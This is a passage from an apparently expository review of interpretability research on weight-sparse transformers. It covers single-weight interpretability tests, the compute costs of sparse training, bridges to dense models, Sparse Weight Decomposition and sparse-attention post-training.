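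Setting weights to zero doesn't by itself guarantee smaller circuits. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, image models pruned after training had larger circuits than the dense original at every setting of the size penalty. With 90 percent of weights at zero, their circuits were also slightly less faithful. Those models had lost almost all their accuracy, so the results are weak evidence about models trained with a limit on nonzero weights. They do show that researchers need to measure whether the sparse or the dense model has smaller circuits in each case.

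Researchers could repeat the OpenAI measurements without training new models, since the weights are public and Drori's code includes the pruning algorithm. They would need to fix the normalisation and the final scale, let an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to switch off, and test on prompts where competing rules give different answers. Several pruning runs per model would show how much the circuits depend on chance. The first comparison to repeat is between narrow and wide models with the same L0, because the claim that extra width makes a model more interpretable depends on it.

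## Can single weights be understood without choosing a task first?

A minority of weights can be understood without choosing a task first. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, July 2026) tests whether a short rule can predict where in ordinary text a single weight matters. About 15 percent of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model passed, compared with almost none in two dense models.

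In this test, the researchers remove one weight at a time and leave the rest of the model intact, so the results, unlike the circuit results, don't depend on a chosen task or on the pruning algorithm that Drori criticised. In an April 2026 note by Lin and colleagues, Marin-Llobet described the goal as writing a Python function that correctly predicts when a weight matters.

### From a weight to a rule

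The procedure has four steps, all automatic:

1. The researchers run the model on a body of text twice, once unchanged and once with the weight set to zero. At every token they compare the two sets of next-token probabilities by their KL divergence, the sum of p · ln(p/q) over the vocabulary. Here p is a probability from the unchanged model and q is the matching one from the altered model. If removing the weight turns a 90–10 split between two tokens into 60–40, the divergence is 0.23. If it changes nothing, the divergence is zero.
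2. They rank the tokens by divergence and keep those that make up the top 90 percent of the total, along with up to eight tokens of context on either side.
3. A language model (Gemini 3 Flash in the main experiments) reads these examples and writes a short Python function that returns true or false for any position in a text. The researchers collect 100 such rules for each weight.
4. They test each rule by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule holds, and keep the rule with the best score.

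One weight in layer 6 of OpenAI's model connects residual channel 690 to neuron 1203. Its rule checks whether the current token is `import` or `from`. Removing the weight raises the average loss by 0.00042. This increase disappears if the weight is restored only on those two tokens, but remains in full if it is restored on all other tokens instead.

### Scoring a rule

Two numbers measure how well a rule fits. Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight is back only where the rule holds. Inverse is the share that disappears when the weight is back only where the rule does not hold. A good rule has high recovery and low inverse:

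recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the rule holds − original loss) / damage

inverse = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the rule fails − original loss) / damage

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

The damage is the rise in loss from removing the weight everywhere. Here is an invented example:

| Where the weight is present | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | 2.3400 |
| Nowhere | 2.3410 |
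| Only where the rule holds | 2.3401 |
| Only where the rule fails | 2.3408 |

The damage is 0.0010. Recovery is 1 − 0.0001/0.0010, or 0.9, and inverse is 1 − 0.0008/0.0010, or 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery (0.9) and 1 − inverse (0.8), so it is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75, so this weight qualifies.

A rule that is always true would score perfectly, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, but would explain nothing. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore reject any rule that holds on more than half of all tokens. A rule that picked tokens at random would score roughly the share of tokens it picked, so with this limit, chance alone should give at most about 0.5.

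The 50 percent cap is still generous. A rule that holds on 45 percent of tokens can pass by capturing 75 percent of a weight's effect, which is less than twice what a random rule of the same breadth would capture. A rule that captures the same share with 1 percent of tokens is much more informative, but both count equally toward the pass rate.

Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1, because a weight can help on some tokens and hurt on others. In Drori's sparse model, the rule for one weight picks out the word "as" and has a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. These scores would result if the weight helped by 122 units on "as" and hurt by 22 units elsewhere, for a net benefit of 100. For weights with very small effects, however, a recovery above 1 may just be numerical noise.

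### How many weights pass

Choosing the best of 100 rules on the text used to write them favours rules that fit by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore split each body of text into 12 slices. They write the rules and choose the best one on the first slice, then score it on the others.

They applied the test to OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small public dense model trained on a broad mix of text:

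| Model | Same text | One new slice | Ten new slices (robust rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The robust rate is much lower because a weight's score must average at least 0.75 over ten slices, instead of passing on just one. The average must also be clearly above what an uninterpretable weight could get, given how much the score varies between slices. Of the weights that passed on one new slice, more than half also pass this stricter test in Drori's sparse model, compared with fewer than 20 percent in the two dense models.

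The rate for OpenAI's model falls by more than half, but part of that drop may come from a change of sample. If the published margins of error are ordinary sampling errors, the first two figures for this model are based on about 150 weights and the robust rate on about 440.

In the sparse models, about 85 to 90 percent of the difference in scores between weights persists when the text changes, so the scores mostly reflect the weights themselves. In Pythia-70m, 47 percent persists, so whether a weight looks interpretable depends heavily on the text used.

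The abstract's range of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models matches none of the columns, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't explain how they calculated it. In the abstract of an earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, they reported 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. Those figures match the column for one new slice. The robust rates are better to cite because they come from the strictest test.

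Even the robust rates depend partly on which language model writes the rules. Across four such models, the pass rate varied by up to about 30 percentage points, with stronger rule-writing models finding more rules that worked. That variation is larger than the gap between the sparse and dense models in the table. But the four transformers ranked in the same order whichever model wrote the rules, and at every passing score and number of candidate rules the researchers tried. The evidence that sparse models have more interpretable weights is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

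### Nine inputs to a digit detector

Neuron 1863 in OpenAI's sparse model is active mainly on numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the procedure produced a separate rule for each. Some weights matter on single digits, some on two-digit numbers and others on three-digit numbers, while a few have more general rules. The neuron apparently combines several narrower signals that its activation alone doesn't reveal.

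This is possible because the neuron has so few inputs. A neuron in a dense model takes input from every residual channel, and most of those weights would probably have no usable rule. Even for this neuron, removing some of the nine weights changes the loss by less than 0.00001, which makes their scores unreliable.

A neuron in Drori's sparse model is a harder case. It is strongly active on speech verbs such as "whispered" and has 86 nonzero inputs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the largest effects on individual predictions and sorted them into groups:

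| Where the weights matter | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Speech verbs, such as "said" and "shouted" | 6 |
| Verbs of thinking, such as "believed" | 3 |
| "Would" and "could" | 1 |
| Commas and full stops | 7 |
| Narrower cases, such as the word "as" | 3 |

The weights for speech verbs raise the neuron's activation, and those for verbs of thinking lower it, which helps the neuron distinguish two similar kinds of verb. The label for the "would" and "could" weight fails the test, with a recovery of only 0.27, but the researchers kept it because it fits with the neighbouring weights. The effects of the other 66 inputs were too small to analyse.

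In the string-closing circuit, the weights that carry the two kinds of opening quotation mark into the first-layer neurons scored 0.99 and 0.98.

### Large effects are easier to explain

The weights whose removal changes the loss most are the most likely to be interpretable. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001 pass the robust test. The dense models have very few weights with effects that large, and the sample from Pythia-70m has none.

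Numerical noise explains part of this pattern. It accounts for most of the change in loss when that change is below about 0.000001, so even a correct rule can't reliably score well there. But weights with large effects may also have clearer roles. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner and colleagues found that the connections with the largest effects on a dense model's output were overwhelmingly helpful, while those with moderate effects were a mix of helpful and harmful. Training puts strong pressure on the most influential connections to be helpful, and little on the rest.

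Removing one weight at a time can underestimate how important a weight is. If two weights do the same job, removing either one may change little because the other still works. The bracket circuit has this kind of redundancy, since layer 3 repeats a computation from layer 2.

### When a weight matters and what it does

A rule predicts where a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight computes there. The rule for the `import` weight doesn't show which next tokens the weight makes more likely, or how neuron 1203 combines the weight's contribution with its other inputs. Reconstructing an algorithm would still require following the connections from one node to the next.

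The rules also describe only nearby text. Most depend only on whether the current token is in a short list, and even the longer ones rarely involve tokens more than two or three positions away. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found no rules for information that has to be tracked across a whole prompt, such as whether a string is still open. A weight that depends on the type of a variable defined many lines earlier would probably fail the test even if its role were simple.

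A rule's score can depend heavily on how many earlier tokens it can use. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When rules could also use up to eight previous tokens, the score rose to 0.83. The researchers therefore regard their rates as a lower bound on what the method could find. This is reasonable with respect to the rule language, but the generous limit on breadth may raise the rates.

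Most nonzero weights remain unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but only because they count the zeros as explained. If 99 percent of a matrix's 10,000 weights are zero, then at the robust rate for OpenAI's model, about 15 of the 100 nonzero weights have a reliable rule and about 85 don't. The rates cover only MLP weights, so they don't show how readable the attention weights are.

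### Differences in data and missing controls

Drori's two models are the cleanest comparison because they were trained and tested on the same collection of stories. The robust rate is about six times higher in the sparse model. However, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't report the dense model's loss, so it is unclear whether the two models are equally capable.

The study has no such counterpart for OpenAI's sparse model. Python has many fixed keywords, and a rule that looks for `import` is easier to write than one for a feature of English prose, so the model's higher rate could come partly from its training data. OpenAI has released three dense models of different widths trained on its own Python dataset, which would be better controls.

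The text used to test OpenAI's model is also an imperfect match for its training data. That data isn't public, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used CodeParrot, a collection of ordinary Python code. The model's loss on CodeParrot is 2.34, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 10 percent for the right token. Its loss on English stories is 3.70, so CodeParrot is clearly closer to what it was trained on. But the sparse models in OpenAI's main grid reached losses of about 0.9 to 1.3 on the kind of data they were trained on. Some weights may therefore have clearer or different roles on the original training data than they appear to have on CodeParrot.

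The study doesn't vary L0, width or activation sparsity separately, so it can't map the capability-interpretability frontier. The two sparse models differ in data, size and training as well as in their share of zero weights, so none of these differences alone can be identified as the cause of the gap between their pass rates of 15.0 and 9.6 percent. To map the frontier, researchers could run the test on the grid of models that Gao and colleagues released and plot the results against pretraining loss. They would need to report the number of unexplained weights as well as the pass rate. At a pass rate of 15 percent, a model with 10 million nonzero weights would have 8.5 million unexplained weights, while a model with 1 million would have 850,000.

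## What does weight sparsity cost, and can the method reach ordinary dense models?

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse transformer needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of comparable capability. They conclude that it will be infeasible to train frontier models this way or to use the method to explain one completely. For weight sparsity to help explain the models people use, researchers must either learn something about dense models from small sparse ones or find sparse connections in an existing dense model.

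### Why zeros cost as much as other weights

A chip takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number, unless it can skip the operation. In practice, chips process every position in a weight-sparse model's matrices, including the zeros.

The scaling laws described earlier give a similar estimate of the extra compute. Extrapolated to 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, they imply that a sparse model matches a dense model that has 2.0 to 3.6 times as many nonzero weights. The chip still processes 1,000 positions for each nonzero weight, so the sparse model takes roughly 280 to 500 times as much arithmetic per token as the dense model. At 1 in 100, the same calculation gives 30 to 45 times. If a chip could skip every zero without extra work, the sparse model would need less arithmetic than the dense model it matches, because it has fewer nonzero weights.

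Current chips can't do this because they get most of their speed from working on solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, a widely used Nvidia processor, units called Tensor Cores perform about 989 trillion half-precision operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. To keep the Tensor Cores busy, a program copies contiguous blocks of a matrix into fast memory and multiplies blocks of up to 128 by 256 numbers at a time. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, a block of that size contains about 33 of them. Almost no blocks are empty, so the program can skip very few.

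The alternative is to collect the nonzero weights one by one and multiply them on the slower units. The Tensor Cores are about 16 times faster, so if both ran at full speed, this method could match them when about 6 percent of the weights are nonzero. But fetching scattered numbers is slow, and Gao and colleagues found that this method is faster only when fewer than 1 percent of the weights are nonzero.

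A chip designed for sparse models would narrow the efficiency gap with dense models but not close it. Such a chip must be able to send any weight to any arithmetic circuit, and the wiring for this takes up space that a dense design can use for more arithmetic circuits. Gao and colleagues therefore think models with freely scattered zeros cannot match the hardware efficiency of dense ones.

### Partial remedies

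Below 1 percent density, special routines for the slower units save time over the Tensor Cores. Suppose they break even at exactly 1 percent and their running time is proportional to the number of nonzero weights. A model with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 would then run about ten times faster than on the Tensor Cores, but it would still take tens of times as long to run as a dense model.

Between 1 and 50 percent density, Nvidia's chips support a different shortcut called 2:4 sparsity. If every group of four neighbouring weights contains at least two zeros, the Tensor Cores can skip half the work. Very sparse matrices meet this condition almost automatically, but the speedup is at most twofold, even if 99 percent of the weights are zero. It was generally smaller in Gao and colleagues' tests.

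Choosing which values to keep also takes significant time, because AbsTopK runs throughout the model on every token and a similar operation selects the weights after every training step. The standard routine in PyTorch, the software library used, sorts the values, but it is much faster to guess a cut-off, count how many values exceed it and adjust the guess until the count is right. An approximate count seems to be enough for most of training, as long as the last few steps are exact. But one approximate method worked on groups of weights that happened to line up with matrix rows, which created unintended structure and made training worse.

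The weight-sparse mixtures of experts that Gao and colleagues suggest could also save computation, because a chip can easily skip a whole expert. But dense models already use mixtures of experts too, so this wouldn't necessarily narrow the efficiency gap between weight-sparse and dense models.

### What stays dense during training

Training is harder to speed up than running a finished model. For each weight matrix, a training step has three multiplications of about equal cost:

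1. The forward pass multiplies the activations by the weights.
2. The backward pass multiplies the incoming gradients by the weights, to pass them on to earlier layers.
3. The weight update multiplies the activations by the incoming gradients, to get a gradient for each weight.

The first two multiplications involve the sparse weight matrix, so a good routine can skip its zeros. The third doesn't involve that matrix, and it produces a gradient for every position, including those where the weight is zero. Even if the first two took no time, a training step would be only three times as fast.

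Most of these gradients have no lasting effect, because masking resets nearly all the updated weights to zero. But the training procedure has to compute the updates before it can determine which weights to keep. Gao and colleagues suggest approximating this selection or spreading it over many steps, as RigL does by looking for new connections only at regular intervals.

AdamW also keeps two moments for every position, including those where the weight is zero. A model with 400 million positions and 400,000 nonzero weights therefore needs 800 million moments, or 2,000 per nonzero weight. The researchers tried keeping only the most important moments, but this always made training noticeably worse unless they kept a large number. They list several optimizers that need less memory as options to try.

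Part of the current inefficiency therefore comes from Gao and colleagues' choice to prioritise quick experiments over training speed. Their setup can't yet use most of the faster routines, and adapting it would have slowed their research. They think the software problems are solvable, but they don't expect to scale up drastically without further work on efficiency. The hardware disadvantage would remain even if the software problems were solved.

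### How bridges connect a sparse model to a dense one

Dense models will continue to need less compute than weight-sparse ones, so Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They start with a trained dense model and train a weight-sparse model beside it, with translators called bridges between the two. There is one bridge before every attention block and every MLP, so a pair of 4-layer models has eight.

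Each bridge has an encoder that predicts the sparse model's residual vector from the dense model's, using a linear map followed by AbsTopK, and a decoder that maps linearly in the other direction. A bridge therefore has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but its features are the residual channels of a working model, whose sparse weights show how those channels connect.

Training adds three terms to the ordinary pretraining loss. In the formulas below, hᵢ is the residual vector before block i, and d and s mark the dense and sparse models. The encoder is fᵢ, the decoder is gᵢ, and yᵈ is the dense model's normal prediction. Sᵢ and Dᵢ mean running the sparse and dense models, respectively, from block i onwards.

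**Matching activations.** Each part of the bridge should predict the other model's activations accurately:

Σᵢ [ NMSE(fᵢ(hᵢᵈ), hᵢˢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(hᵢˢ), hᵢᵈ) ]

NMSE is a normalised mean squared error, which measures the error relative to the scale of the target.

**From dense to sparse.** If the dense model runs up to block i and the sparse model takes over from there, the final prediction should be the same as the dense model's:

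Σᵢ KL(yᵈ, Sᵢ(fᵢ(hᵢᵈ)))

**From sparse to dense.** The same should hold if the sparse model goes first:

Σᵢ KL(yᵈ, Dᵢ(gᵢ(hᵢˢ)))

KL is the same divergence that the study of single weights used. The last two terms matter because a bridge can have a small squared error and still cause a serious mistake. If the type of quotation mark accounts for a tiny part of the residual vector, a bridge could lose it and still match the vector closely. The hybrid model would then predict the wrong quotation mark, and the KL terms would penalise that error.

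Ideally, every mixture of dense and sparse blocks would work. Eight blocks allow 256 (2⁸) mixtures, and each additional block doubles that number. Gao and colleagues train only on hybrids that switch once from one model to the other, and treat these as an approximation to the full set.

### Two steering experiments

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one channel in a sparse model, translating that change to the dense model, and checking whether the dense model's behaviour changed as expected. To choose the channel, they pruned the sparse model to find the circuit for a task, then picked by hand a channel that seemed to matter for the task and to represent something recognisable.

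The change they add to the dense model's activations at token t is:

Δₜ = strength · c · (a′ₜ − aₜ) · r

Here aₜ is the channel's activation on the actual prompt and a′ₜ is its activation on a prompt with the opposite answer. The vector r is this channel's part of the bridge, and c corrects for the different scales of the two residual streams. The strength runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full difference).

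The first experiment used the string task with a 4-layer dense model and a 4-layer sparse one. The sparse model had a circuit much like the one described earlier, including a channel that classifies the type of quotation mark. The researchers gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote and shifted this channel towards its value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

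In the second, the model has to continue `while True` with a colon and `return True` with a new line. The researchers used the same dense model but a different sparse model, with a channel that is strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, which should all end in a colon. On code ending in `return True`, they moved this channel towards its value for `while True`. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that they changed only part of the dense model's information about the line. They also made the change late, just before the last MLP, when the dense model may already have computed some of its answer elsewhere.

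These results suggest that the bridges can find directions that influence the dense model, but they are weaker evidence that the dense model reaches its answer through the same steps as the sparse one. A researcher can often steer a model without knowing its algorithm, for example by adding the difference between its own activations on two prompts. To test whether the steps match, researchers would have to use the sparse circuit to predict a less obvious failure of the dense model, as they did for the sparse model that averages over brackets.

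The two experiments also needed two sparse models, so it is unclear whether one sparse model could explain many behaviours of the same dense model.

### Do sparse and dense models find the same things hard?

Gao and colleagues found that the tokens that are hard for sparse models to predict are mostly hard for dense models too. The two kinds of model have strongly correlated per-token losses, about as strongly correlated as those of two dense models that differ only in their random initialization.

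Some correlation is inevitable, because any competent model predicts a closing bracket more easily than the name of a new variable. The comparison between two dense models is more informative, since it shows how much agreement to expect from models of the same kind. By this measure, training with sparse weights doesn't give a model unusual strengths and weaknesses.

But models can make the same mistakes for different reasons. Two students who use different methods may still both fail the hardest questions in an exam. The researchers describe the correlation as preliminary evidence that the models behave somewhat similarly. Long nested lists also mislead dense models, which suggests a similarity too, but the dense models may be misled for a different reason.

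### Factorising the weights of a trained model

Instead of training a sparse model beside a dense one, Yan and colleagues rewrite the dense model's own weights. Their method, Sparse Weight Decomposition (August 2026), replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

This inserts new units between the matrix's inputs and outputs. Each unit reads from the inputs where its column of A is nonzero and writes to the outputs where its row of B is nonzero. A unit that reads from 20 channels and writes to 30 has 50 connections but contributes to 600 (20 × 30) entries of the product. A dense matrix can therefore be described with far fewer nonzero weights.

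The method looks for the factors that best reproduce the matrix's outputs on real activations h, within a budget of K nonzero entries:

minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

The method alternates between the two factors, improving one while holding the other fixed. This doesn't guarantee the best solution, but it needs little data. For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, a factorisation fitted on 16,384 tokens of text had half as many nonzero entries as the original and raised the loss by only 0.0009. The transcoders in the comparison used about 2 million tokens to get similar results. A variant works from the weights alone, without any text. It reproduces the matrix itself more closely but, when the factors are very sparse, preserves the model's behaviour less well.

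Yan and colleagues also replaced one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, and the loss hardly changed. This is a fairly easy test because the rest of the model stays intact.

They attempted a full replacement only on GPT-2 Small, which has 48 attention and MLP matrices in its 12 layers. The small errors in each matrix added up, and the loss was 3.90. They then adjusted the nonzero values by further training without adding any connections, which brought the loss down to 3.44. For comparison, they trained a weight-sparse model of the same dimensions from scratch:

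| | Factorised GPT-2 | Sparse model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights in the layers | 26.8 million | 26.8 million |
| Text used | 20.6 million tokens | 2.9 billion tokens |
| Loss | 3.44 | 3.45 |

The factorised model used less than 1 percent as much text, not counting the text GPT-2 had already learned from. Anyone who wants to study an existing model still benefits from this saving.

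The comparison is weaker evidence about the weight-sparse transformers in the OpenAI work, because the sparse model here is much denser. About 32 percent of the weights in its layers are nonzero, compared with 1 percent or less in the sparsest OpenAI models, and the model has no limit on activations. Yan and colleagues also measured it partway through its planned training, before it had reached its final sparsity.

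The sparse model's circuits were about as good as the factorised model's on two tasks. On two others, removing the selected units barely hurt performance or even improved it. This might be because the search could select only MLP neurons in the sparse model, but could also select attention units in the factorised one. One of those last two tasks is indirect-object identification, which the circuit of 26 attention heads mentioned earlier performs.

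The factorised units are also hard to interpret. The fully factorised GPT-2 has 768 units per matrix, or 36,864 in total, and each unit has about 730 connections on average, compared with about 10 for each of the main components of the string circuit. Yan and colleagues examined six of the units that matter most when the model has to name a later year than one in the prompt. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements in ordinary text, and two to syntax or names. This is encouraging, but the six were among the highest-ranked units for a task about numbers.

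A matrix can also have many approximate factorisations. The units depend on the text, the starting point and the chosen sparsity, so two researchers could get different circuits from the same model. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their circuits as specific to the task and procedure. They released their code as *Sparse Weight Decomposition*, with settings for every main experiment but without the factorised models.

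### Making attention sparse instead

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave the weights dense and limit which tokens can exchange information. In an ordinary attention head, every earlier token gets at least a tiny share of attention, so information can come from anywhere in the text. Their method adds a gate for each pair of tokens that is either open or closed:

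probability that the gate is open = sigmoid(qᵢ · kⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the receiving token's query and kⱼ is the sending token's key. If the gate is closed, no information passes between the two tokens in that head. The gates use the queries and keys the model already has, so training can start from its existing weights.

The training procedure then closes as many gates as possible while keeping the loss within a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the limit and decreases when it is above, which lets the model recover.

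| Model | Parameters | Original loss | Loss afterwards | Connections between tokens that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

Draye and colleagues describe this as retaining the original loss, but they set both limits slightly above it. For OLMo, a rise of 0.047 in loss means the typical probability of the right token falls by about 5 percent of its previous value. The model largely kept its performance on various standard tests.

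Very few connections remain. A 64-token text, the length used for GPT-2, has 2,080 pairs in which a token can attend to itself or an earlier one. If the percentage refers to these pairs, an average GPT-2 head uses about five of them. An average OLMo head, on 512-token texts, uses about 580 of 131,000, or roughly one per token.

This made circuits smaller. On a task that requires copying a letter from earlier in the prompt, 9 attention heads accounted for 90 percent of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 heads in the original. Across all tasks, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

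These numbers aren't comparable with the 16-fold reduction in weight-sparse transformers, because an edge here is a connection through attention, not a single weight. Draye and colleagues also selected most of their circuits separately for each prompt, whereas an OpenAI circuit has to work on all of a task's prompts. When they used one ranking for a whole task, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original to name a later year. They suspect the sparse model uses different circuits for different examples of the task.

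The method also helps with circuit tracing, which usually leaves attention patterns unexplained. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2. In the sparse version, about one-sixteenth as many token pairs accounted for 90 percent of the influence between features, and computing a diagram took minutes instead of hours.

Each of the two models took about 14 days to train, GPT-2 on one H100 and OLMo on eight. This is much more practical than training a 7-billion-parameter weight-sparse model from scratch. But every neuron still has thousands of connections, and the method doesn't discourage superposition in the residual stream or the MLPs.

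The three ways of working with an existing model make different things sparse:

| | What becomes sparse | What stays dense | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges (Gao and colleagues) | The weights of a second model | The original model | 4 layers |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition (Yan and colleagues) | Connections to and from new units inside each matrix | Activations | GPT-2 Small in full, one matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model |
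| Sparse attention (Draye and colleagues) | Connections between tokens | All weights and MLP activations | 7 billion parameters |

Only bridges are meant to produce connections as sparse as those in the OpenAI circuits, and researchers have tested them on the smallest models. Draye and colleagues suggest combining their method with sparse weights because the two restrict different parts of the computation.

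### Two proposals for scaling

OpenAI wants to either extract sparse circuits from existing dense models or find more efficient ways to train interpretable models. Gao and colleagues make two more specific proposals.

The first is to train a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and study them as biologists study fruit flies. If sparse and dense models of all sizes use the same basic circuits, researchers could catalogue the circuits in the sparse ones to learn what to look for in a frontier model. In the post announcing their paper, Gao and colleagues call a fully interpretable model of moderate size their main hope, and say that one at GPT-3's level could greatly help researchers develop a general theory of cognition. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* also defends the goal of complete understanding, at a time when some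 researchers have turned to more modest goals, and cites the work on sparse circuits as evidence of progress.

Interpretable sparse models are still a long way from matching GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The older scaling law suggests that a sparse model can match a dense model with at most 3.65 times as many parameters as the sparse model has nonzero weights. At that limit, matching GPT-3 would take about 48 billion nonzero weights, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions. Better training methods now let much smaller dense models do well, but even if 7 billion dense parameters were enough, a sparse model would still need about 1.9 billion nonzero weights.

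The second proposal is to explain only a particular behaviour of a frontier model, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking, by training a bridged sparse model only on text where that behaviour might appear. The sparse model wouldn't have to match everything the frontier model can do, so it could be much smaller. Gao and colleagues think this could be useful for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

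Training on narrow data carries the same risk as pruning on narrow prompts, which left many of Drori's circuits following the wrong rule. A sparse model trained only on examples of deception could learn a shortcut that works on those examples. The bridges would be least reliable on unfamiliar text, where they matter most for a safety case. Deception is also much harder to specify than a choice between two quotation marks.

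Both proposals would produce circuits too large for people to study by hand. Each simple circuit takes about a day of work, so researchers would need to automate most of the process. Gao and colleagues expect sparse circuits to help by giving automated tools simpler parts to describe. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

### What researchers have built since

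A year after the OpenAI paper, nobody seems to have published a weight-sparse model anywhere near GPT-3's level, or a bridged model for deception or any similar behaviour.

Public work on bridges is much smaller in scale. Drori's code for *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* includes bridge training, which OpenAI's code lacks. It also trains sparse models about three times as fast, which supports the view that better software can make sparse training more efficient. The post reports no experiments with bridges, but a public model called *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625* uses them to connect a 2-layer sparse model to a small dense one. The sparse model is 1,024 channels wide, has 1 nonzero weight in 64, and was trained on 3 billion tokens of simple stories.

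Other researchers have studied the existing models more closely, as in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, or tried other kinds of sparsity. *Sparse Transformer*, from October 2026, limits MLP activations instead of weights. Its main model scores 0.866 on an automated test of neuron interpretability, and its fitted law suggests that a moderately wider model can make up for the capability lost to very sparse activations. The model is meant mainly to let researchers check whether their tools recover neurons that are already readable.
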